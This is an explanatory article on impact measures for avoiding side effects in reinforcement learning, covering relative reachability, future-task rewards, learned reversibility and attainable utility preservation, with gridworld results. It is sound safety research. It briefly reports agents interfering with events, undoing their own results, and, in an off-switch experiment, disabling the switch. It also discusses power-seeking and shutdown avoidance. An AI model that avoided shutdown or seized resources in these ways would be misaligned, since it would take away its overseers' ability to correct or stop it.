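# Value-Agnostic Impact Measures as a Fallback for Features Missing from Learned Side-Effect Penalties

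## Learned side-effect penalties and the three ways a feature can be missing

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards, a side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer would not want. For example, a cleaning robot might break a vase on its way to the sink. With a learned penalty, the designer finds out from people which changes they mind, through questions, feedback or demonstrations, and penalises the agent for those changes. Alternatively, the designer can penalise the agent for changing the world, or its own options, more than some baseline behaviour would have (usually doing nothing). An impact measure is a number for the amount of change relative to that baseline, and it is value-agnostic if its computation uses no information about what people value.

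A learned penalty covers only the features its data covers, and a home or a street contains far more than anyone will ever ask about. Value-agnostic measures are the obvious candidates for covering the missing features. The main ones are relative reachability, which penalises a loss of reachable states, and attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue arbitrary goals. How much they can help depends on why a feature is missing.

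### States, rewards and values

The standard model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

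The discount factor shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from there:

$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

The Q-value of an action is what the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

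$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

Impact measures rely heavily on the no-op, an action in which the agent does nothing for a step. The surroundings may still change during a no-op. For example, a toy train keeps running around its track.

Most work on side effects describes a state by its features, such as the robot's location, whether a door is open, or how many vases are broken. The set of states is every combination of feature values. Two yes-or-no features make four states, and each additional one doubles the number.

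### How people's preferences become a penalty

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task is. Designers get the environment part wrong more often, because it has to cover everything that could happen outside the task, while the task is the thing they were already thinking about. A learned penalty estimates this environment part. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum over features:

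$$R(s) = R_{\text{task}}(s) - \lambda \sum_i w_i f_i(s)$$

Here $f_i(s)$ is the value of feature $i$, $w_i$ is how much people mind it, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily side effects count relative to the task. Suppose a broken vase has weight 5, a dirty carpet has weight 1, $\lambda$ is 1, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The agent will then dirty the carpet to save three steps, but it won't break the vase. A feature with weight zero drops out of the sum, so the agent will sacrifice it for any gain.

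An agent can get the weights by asking the user directly. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh sort features into free ones, which the agent may change, locked ones, which it must not, and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route dirties a carpet. To find which questions could matter, the planner first solves the task with no unknown features locked and notes which of them the best route changes. It then locks subsets of those features and solves the task again, repeating this until no new features turn up. In the example, this identifies the carpet, one door and two boxes as features that could be worth asking about, and leaves out another box and another door because no best route changes them. If the agent may ask about only $k$ features,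 it picks the question with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the best alternative question. Their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with an agent that has no safe policy to start from, and aims to find one, or prove that none exists, with few queries.

Locking a feature is equivalent to giving it a prohibitively large penalty weight. The default therefore protects every feature in the agent's description of the world, including those nobody has mentioned, but no features outside it. Sometimes this leaves the agent no permitted way to do its job.

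An agent can also learn side-effect penalties from feedback on its behaviour. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) had an agent collect penalty signals, fit a random forest to predict the penalty in situations it had not met, and then plan again. A random forest is more flexible than a weighted sum. The new plan may give up a fixed amount of task performance, called the slack, to reduce side effects. They simulated a person who states exact penalties, approves or rejects single actions, corrects the agent as it moves, or demonstrates the task, and also let the agent explore by itself. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Demonstrations did not always work even with a larger budget, because they don't cover states the demonstrator never visited. Under lenient approval, where the person objects only to severe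 side effects, the agent learned nothing about mild ones. For example, a car trained this way would learn not to splash pedestrians but would still drive fast through puddles when nobody was near.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that needs no feedback. People have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so the state of the place already reflects what they want. The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting near-optimally for some number of steps, and searches for the feature weights that make the observed initial state most likely, summing over everything she might have done to produce it. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a room she has been crossing, she probably cares about vases. The method assumes that the robot knows the environment's dynamics and that the designer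 has written the features by hand.

The algorithm also failed in a test where the vase stood on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was therefore no evidence about her preferences, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero and the robot broke the vase. A robot with a relative-reachability penalty, which is computed without reference to Alice, avoided it. The learned version succeeded once Shah and colleagues stopped assuming that the robot knew where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then ran past the vase.

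### Unlisted, discarded and unsensed features

The far-away vase is an unlisted feature. The representation contains it, and the agent can predict that the vase will break, but the learned penalty gives it no weight. Asking more questions or using more varied data could fix this without changing the robot.

A discarded feature is one that the sensors record but the encoder drops. An encoder is a learned function that maps an observation, such as a camera image, to a few numbers called latent features. A delivery robot's encoder might keep the robot's position and the location of walls but lose the difference between a rug and bare floor. Nothing the agent computes from the latent features can then depend on the rug, even though it is in every image.

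An unsensed feature never shows up directly in the observations. If a kitchen robot with a camera but no gas detector nudges a burner tap open, the leak doesn't appear in its images. The definition includes "directly" because later images may show indirect evidence of the leak, such as someone opening all the windows.

A learned penalty is less accurate when a feature is discarded or unsensed, even if people give the right feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this in the 2022 study by removing variables from the representation. In one task, an agent pushes a box across a floor where some surfaces carry a penalty of 10, others a penalty of 5, and the rest none. With the surface type removed, the only state feature left for training was whether the agent was pushing the box. The same recorded situation was then penalized on some occasions and not on others, and learning suffered.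 A model with no surface variable has to give a pushing action the same penalty on a rug as on bare floor, so the penalty can discourage pushing in general but not pushing over the rug in particular. Learning also suffered in the driving task when they removed puddles and pedestrians, which left only the car's speed. The box experiment does not distinguish a surface that the sensors miss from one that an encoder discards, but the regression is the same in both cases.

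*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity, observability and whether they stop the agent from finishing its task. A side effect may be fully observable, partially observable or unobserved, depending on the agent's state representation and sensory input. The survey separates observing an effect from recognising it as a side effect: a robot may detect the scratch it has made on a wall without any indication that people dislike scratches. The scratch is an example of an unlisted feature. Discarded and unsensed features both count as unobserved, since the classification treats representation and sensors together. It seems worth separating them, because retraining an encoder can recover a discarded feature, while an unsensed one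 usually needs new hardware or some indirect clue.

### Why leaving a feature out is not neutral

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which a robot changes features that its objective omits. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person's utility strictly increases with each of them. Resources are limited by a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also strictly increases in every attribute, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot maximises a proxy utility that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes.

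By their first theorem, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one of them were higher, lowering it slightly would free resources that the robot could spend on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the optimisation could not have settled.

An omitted attribute might reach its floor without doing harm, and the second theorem gives the conditions under which harm follows. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually takes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer picked and whichever algorithm the robot runs. The typical reason is diminishing returns, since early trades of an omitted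 attribute for a mentioned one may be worth making but later ones are not.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, where the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, with utility 18. Shifting resources towards the proxy can first raise utility to its maximum of 20, at 5, 5, 5 and 5. But the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility has fallen to roughly 14 although the proxy score has more than doubled from its starting value.

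The result assumes that the robot optimizes its proxy as far as possible and that every attribute competes with the others for resources. In a house, the robot has no reason to touch the many things that don't compete with its task. Problems come from the things that do, such as a vase on the shortest route, since keeping it intact takes extra steps.

Their first remedy is an impact-limited robot, which holds every attribute omitted from the proxy exactly at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, provided the proxy scores the attributes it includes as the person would with the omitted ones fixed. Under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the constraint, the process reaches the best feasible state if a person also keeps choosing new attributes for the proxy.

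This is a very strong theoretical case for limiting impact, but the model stipulates that omitted attributes stay constant and has no mechanism for detecting when one has changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it difficult to make a robot avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes", and they expect robust implementation to remain hard. An agent could at least try to meet the stipulation for unlisted features, because its representation registers changes in them. It is much less clear what the agent would hold constant for discarded and unsensed features.

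### A robot, a vase and a pot plant

In a small example, a robot moves freely between two rooms, A and B. Room A contains a vase, which the robot can permanently break. The representation records whether the vase is intact, but the vase is unlisted: nobody asked about vases, so the learned penalty gives it no weight. The robot can also permanently kill a pot plant, which is unsensed because no sensor reports on it.

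The representation has two features with two values each, which makes 4 states. The world has a third feature, the plant, and so 8.

| State in the representation | States of the world it stands for |
|---|---|
| Room A, vase intact | plant alive, or plant dead |
| Room B, vase intact | plant alive, or plant dead |
| Room A, vase broken | plant alive, or plant dead |
| Room B, vase broken | plant alive, or plant dead |

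Breaking the vase moves the robot from the upper half of the table to the lower half, and no action leads back. Killing the plant leaves the robot in the same row. The table would look the same if a camera recorded the plant but the encoder dropped it.

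## Relative reachability: penalising the loss of options

Once the robot breaks the vase, it can never again reach two of the four states in its representation. It can work this out from its own model of the environment, without knowing that anybody values the vase. Most serious harms also close off states permanently. When someone dies, an archive burns or a lake is poisoned, people can no longer bring about some situations that they could have before. By contrast, an agent can undo most harmless actions, such as crossing a room, in a few steps. An agent that avoids closing off states in general would therefore avoid most serious harms, including those nobody thought to list. It would also leave people able to repair damage they notice only later.

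In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called relative reachability (RR). They expect a built-in penalty of this kind to be more reliable than one learned from human oversight. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021 that such work aims at "minimalistic value alignment", because a general rule like "have little impact" may be easier to capture than everything people want.

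A flat ban on closing off states would be too strict. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and it could never start if the starting state always had to stay reachable. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward instead:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few steps the agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for the omelette. The designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and a bad choice of either can give the agent a reason to misbehave.

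### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, it encourages interference, in which the agent stops people or natural processes from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi travels towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible and takes the world away from its starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

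The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes its own achievement to restore what would have happened anyway. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end and breaks. In the inaction world the vase is broken, so the agent is penalised for the difference at every step after the rescue. Its best plan may be to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

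The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent skipped only its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, it is also off the belt in the comparison world. The agent is therefore penalised for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it.

This creates a problem with delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken anyway. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use inaction rollouts, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing from the current state onwards, makes the same prediction from the baseline state, and compares the two.

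### How to measure the difference

The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Nearby states therefore score higher than distant ones, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the undiscounted case, distance stops mattering and $R$ is the highest probability with which the agent can reach $y$ at all.

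One deviation measure is unreachability, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which is high when the agent can't easily get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

RR looks at every state instead of only the baseline state:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

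For each state $x$, the agent compares how reachable $x$ is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the current state. It counts any drop, ignores any rise, and averages over all states. Because the agent compares states individually, new options can't make up for lost ones. This is an advantage over penalising a fall in empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how many states an agent can reliably bring about. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase and the vase then broke, the agent's empowerment might stay the same despite the loss.

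In the two-room example, take undiscounted reachability and let the robot stand in room A with the vase intact. If it does nothing, all four represented states have reachability 1. If it breaks the vase, the two states with a broken vase still have reachability 1, but the two with an intact vase drop to 0. The penalty is

$$\frac{1+1+0+0}{4} = 0.5$$

The robot now incurs a penalty of $0.5\beta$ for breaking the vase, even though the vase has no weight in the learned penalty. For the same reason, the RR robot in Shah and colleagues' experiment avoided the vase, although Alice's behaviour had given no information about it. The robot incurs no penalty for killing the plant it does not sense, since all four represented states stay reachable.

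Walking to room B also incurs no penalty, because the robot can walk back. With discounting at $\gamma_r = 0.9$, and one step for each move or breakage, the penalty for walking there is about 0.07, since room A and the states the robot can reach only through it are now a step further away. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.475. The discounted version therefore gives inconvenience a small penalty and permanent loss a much larger one.

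The RR penalty also grows with the amount of damage, but each further loss adds only half as much as the one before. Suppose the rooms hold several vases that the robot can break independently. Each breakage halves the number of states it can still reach, so after $k$ breakages the total undiscounted penalty is $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten. Because RR gives every combination of features equal weight, an agent whose task has already forced it to make several irreversible changes would have little reason to spare the next object, however valuable.

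With the stepwise baseline, Krakovna and colleagues replace $R(s;x)$ by its weighted average over the inaction rollout:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, R\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k};\,x\big)$$

where $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ further steps of doing nothing. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks two steps later, and the agent could have saved it at any time before then. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and undiscounted reachability, a state with an intact vase has a rollout value of $0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19$, compared with 1 if the agent had left the vase alone. The agent pays for the difference as soon as it puts the vase down.

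### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in small grid environments. The Sushi environment tests for interference, and the Vase environment, which has a conveyor belt, tests for offsetting. In the Box environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because even after the push to the right, the agent can only return the box to its original position by ending up on the other side of it.

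The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every state-action pair. It trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. The scores are averages over 20 runs, and a score of 1 means the desired behaviour while 0 means the undesired one.

| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0, box in the corner |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | near 1 | near 1 | 0, box in the corner |
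| RR, starting state | 0, takes the sushi | near 1 | near 1 |
| RR, inaction, discounted | near 1 | 0, puts the vase back | near 1 |
| RR, inaction, undiscounted | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| RR, stepwise inaction | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

Undiscounted RR with the inaction baseline avoids offsetting because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty to offset. This holds only if the measure penalises just losses of reachability. An agent using a variant that also penalised gains put the vase back. Attainable utility preservation, which generalises RR from reaching states to collecting arbitrary rewards, also passed all three tests when used with the stepwise baseline.

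With the unreachability penalty and the starting-state baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, but only by accident. The agent can't return to the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect its behaviour. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called this an artifact of the environment.

RR did worse in an environment with an off switch, which ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, the versions of RR that penalise only losses of reachability disabled the switch, while those that penalise changes in both directions did not. This is probably because an agent that has been switched off can reach very few states, so disabling the switch raises reachability above the baseline, which the loss-only versions don't penalise. However, penalising increases also discourages the agent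 from making useful changes.

The scores show how each penalty performs when $\beta$ is well chosen. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best on a function that contained the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. A designer who doesn't know which side effects to expect has no such function. The agent also had a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing.

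### Second thoughts about the stepwise baseline

The 2018 paper favoured the stepwise inaction baseline, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended against it because of the following example. An agent has to open the door of a house to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the inaction rollout predicts a broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty. From then on, the vase also breaks in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the inaction baseline instead runs from the start of the episode, the vase stays intact in the baseline, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

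Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting. Krakovna said on AXRP that she had come to see the problem with the conveyor-belt vase as partly a fault in the task reward, which the agent receives once for rescuing the vase and keeps even if the vase breaks afterwards. In the first version of that environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase back on the belt and took it off to collect the reward again. Rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is intact would solve the problem. But the interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this is hard to do when the good consequences are open-ended. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, the designer would have to specify in advance that helping the patients live longer is part of the task and that the agent shouldn't offset it.

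Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that whether an agent should undo its effects depends on the time scale. An agent should usually clean up after itself within a task, but reversing a change made long ago may do severe harm because other people have made decisions that rely on it. They propose that the agent could plan for a limited number of steps and compare the plan with inaction over the same period. The agent would still ignore effects that occur after that period.

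Defining "doing nothing" is also a problem. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and coffee spills on the seats, so with the stepwise baseline the agent isn't penalised for spilling the coffee itself. The inaction baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, and that world becomes less and less relevant for an agent that runs for years. In 2021 Krakovna still considered the choice of baseline an open problem and thought there might be no elegant answer. Naiff and Goel's review found shortcomings in all three baselines.

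### Future tasks

To compute RR exactly, the agent needs the reachability between every pair of states. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million states and about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that exact RR is not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a set of representative states instead.

The 2020 paper does roughly this, and it also derives the penalty from a reason for caring about side effects in the first place. People will usually want the agent to do other things in the same environment later. If it breaks the vase while crossing the room, nobody can ask it to put flowers in the vase for a dinner party. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent an auxiliary reward for being able to carry out a future task that it doesn't know yet:

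$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach one goal state. The best policy takes $N_i(s)$ steps to get there from $s$. The task has probability $F(i)$, which is the same for all goal states. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. $V_i^*$ is the reachability of the goal, so the agent gets more reward if it keeps more states easy to reach.

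On its own, this reward encourages interference. The paper defines the agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. Suppose a world left alone moves from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ and can never return, but the agent can hold it at $x_0$. Holding it there earns more auxiliary reward than letting it change whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent will interfere unless tasks that need $x_1$ are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need $x_0$.

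To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. Both agents then head for the same goal state, and the real one gets its reward only when both have arrived. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it. In a deterministic environment, where the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, the value of the task is $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The RR penalty for the same goal is

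$$\max(0,\, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$$

The agent cannot influence $\gamma^{n'}$, so maximising the future-task reward is equivalent to minimising the RR penalty. The paper proves that the baseline policy is then optimal when there is no task reward.

The proof covers only deterministic environments. If a person has a 10% chance of coming in to eat the sushi, the agent should compare its behaviour with what would have happened on this occasion, not with an average over all occasions. The paper suggests fixing the random seed, which is possible in a simulator but has no clear equivalent in the real world.

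Krakovna and colleagues compared an exact version, using a sample of 10 future tasks, with a small neural network that estimates the value of any goal from any state. They used Sushi, Box, a Vase environment with no conveyor belt, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In both Sokoban versions, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into positions where it can't get them back out. The coins vanish when the agent picks them up, so the task requires irreversible actions. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and the average number of side effects per episode for the other environments.

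| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins, 2 boxes | Coins, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility (return to the start) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
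| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward stopped working when the task required an irreversible action, because the agent lost the reward anyway and so took the shortest route. The exact future-task agent with a baseline avoided all side effects and interference, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The network could handle three boxes, and about a third of the side effects still remained.

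These results are more convincing than the 2018 ones in one respect, because a designer could choose $\beta$ the same way without knowing what the side effects are. Krakovna and colleagues set it to the highest value that still let the agent do its task (with at least 90% of the full reward for the network). But nobody had yet shown that the method works outside grids. In 2021 Krakovna said that even basic tests, such as an agent crossing a realistic room with vases in it, had not been done.

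*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robot planning. In one example, a robot has to move a block out of the way. A short-sighted planner puts it in a region that the next task needs, so the robot has to move it again. A planner that estimates how much work later tasks will take puts the block elsewhere, even though this takes slightly more work at the start. The later tasks in that paper come from a given set, whereas the future-task method treats every state as a possible goal and so needs no information about what people will ask for.

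### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Another way around the all-pairs problem is to learn from experience which changes are permanent. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) investigated whether an agent could learn the asymmetry between past and future from its observations, as people can tell when a film of a breaking vase is running backwards. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues turned this into a simple training task. They take pairs of observations from the agent's recorded experience, shuffle each pair, and train a neural network to predict which came first.

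Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, uses a glass and a rubber ball to explain why this works. A glass that falls from a table and shatters is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the network can order the two observations with near certainty. A ball bounces back up, so either observation may come first, and the network can do no better than 50%. If the network's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, the agent treats the change as irreversible. The agent can then either receive a fixed penalty for such actions or reject them and choose again. The pairs of observations come from a limited time window, because events far apart tend to be either trivial or impossible to order.

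In the most relevant experiment, an agent has to cross a field to reach a goal. It can take a roundabout path or walk on the grass, which turns brown wherever the agent steps, but the task reward doesn't account for the grass. A standard agent tended to cut across and spoiled some of it. An agent with the irreversibility penalty kept to the path and avoided all the damage. It protected this unlisted feature without any information about whether people like grass.

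The method also helped in Sokoban, where only about 1% of actions are irreversible and undoing a push can take 17 actions. The agent with the penalty got stuck less often and solved virtually all of the 1,000 test levels. Around half of Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push, so the penalty did not stop the agent from making one when necessary. In a pole-balancing task, an agent that chose actions at random but rejected those the network classified as irreversible reached the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard agents typically managed fewer than 3,000.

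Learned reversibility needs much less computation than RR, but it loses some of what RR was designed to provide. The penalty is fixed, so an action that breaks a hundred vases gets the same penalty as one that breaks a single vase. There is also no inaction baseline, so a customer eating sushi looks as irreversible as the agent throwing it away, which could bring back the incentive to interfere. The network's estimates also depend on how the agent behaved. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, point out that reversible actions can look irreversible if the agent rarely retraces its steps.

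Sorstkins and colleagues replace the network with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to a state within a set number of steps, and add a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out badly. Falls dropped by over 99.8% in CliffWalking, a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and illegal actions dropped by at least 99.9% in a simulated taxi task. However, ablations that removed one component at a time showed that most of the gain came from the rollback. A simulator can restore the previous state on demand, but a robot that has just broken a vase can't, so the results provide little evidence of how well the reversibility estimate would prevent side effects.

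Most later work on reversibility has a different aim from RR. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states and uses it to decide when a robot learning on its own should call a person. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting their environment. Impact penalties have developed mainly through AUP, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on.

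*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), which deals with language models that use software tools, cites both RR and learned reversibility as forerunners. In its system, however, the designer labels each tool by hand as harmless, correctable or destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, although the mailbox has only gained a message. Models trained on these labels learned to ask for confirmation before destructive actions, but this behaviour carried over only partly to tools not seen in training.

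## Attainable utility preservation: penalising changes in the ability to pursue random goals

Relative reachability tracks the states an agent can still reach, but people rarely want to reach a state just once. They want a machine to keep running or a floor to stay clean. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) covers these more general goals. The attainable utility of a goal is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could still get if it pursued that goal from now on. An AUP agent works on its task but receives a penalty whenever an action raises or lowers its attainable utility for a set of auxiliary goals. These goals are used only to compute the penalty, and the designer can draw them at random.

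Alexander Turner, who developed AUP as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, argues that even random goals can protect some of what people care about, because most goals depend on the same things.

### The argument from power

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers revise the function after seeing what went wrong. A revision is enough if a factory robot drives to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot breaks an expensive machine on the way. The designers therefore need the agent to stay able to do well on the correct goal, even though nobody has specified that goal yet.

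This is possible because different goals need many of the same things. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine with every goal that involves something it could have made. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the essay that introduced AUP, Turner calls power a common currency for achieving goals, and defines it as a position that makes arbitrary goals easier to achieve. An agent that loses power gets worse at achieving almost any goal. So if an action barely changes what the agent could achieve on a sample of arbitrary goals, the agent has probably kept most of its power, and with it the ability to pursue the correct goal.

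The same idea is behind the worry that advanced AI agents with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown (instrumental convergence), which would bring them into conflict with people. Turner expects random auxiliary goals to work for the same reason. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he proves that in a range of environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open. For AUP itself, he expresses only a "hope" that an agent that can still optimise random goals can also still optimise the correct one.

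The argument is strongest for damage that greatly reduces the agent's power, such as wrecking the factory. It is weaker for damage to things that people treasure but that have little other use. A household robot that burns a box of old family letters remains about as powerful as before. Whether the penalty reflects such a loss depends on how the designer samples the random goals.

### Computing the penalty

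The auxiliary goals are $n$ reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which together form the auxiliary set. $Q_i^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ for goal $R_i$, so it gives the attainable utility for that goal if the agent takes action $a$ now. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the no-op. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), which took AUP from small grids to the much larger game SafeLife, the agent receives the reward

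$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing) \,\big|$$

For each auxiliary goal, the agent compares what it could achieve after the action with what it could achieve after doing nothing for a step. The penalty is the average absolute difference over all the goals, and its formula does not refer to vases or human preferences. Because the baseline is stepwise inaction, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

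In the two-room example, suppose the robot is in room A with the vase intact and $\gamma = 0.9$. For each of two auxiliary goals, the designer gives each of the four represented states a random reward between 0 and 1. One goal happens to give the highest reward when the vase is intact and the other when it is broken.

| | Intact-vase goal | Broken-vase goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in room A, vase intact | 0.9 | 0.2 |
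| Reward in room B, vase intact | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward in room A, vase broken | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward in room B, vase broken | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Value after doing nothing | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Value after breaking the vase | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Value after walking to room B | 8.3 | 7.57 |
| Penalty for breaking the vase | 2.07 | 0.63 |
| Penalty for walking to room B | 0.63 | 0.66 |

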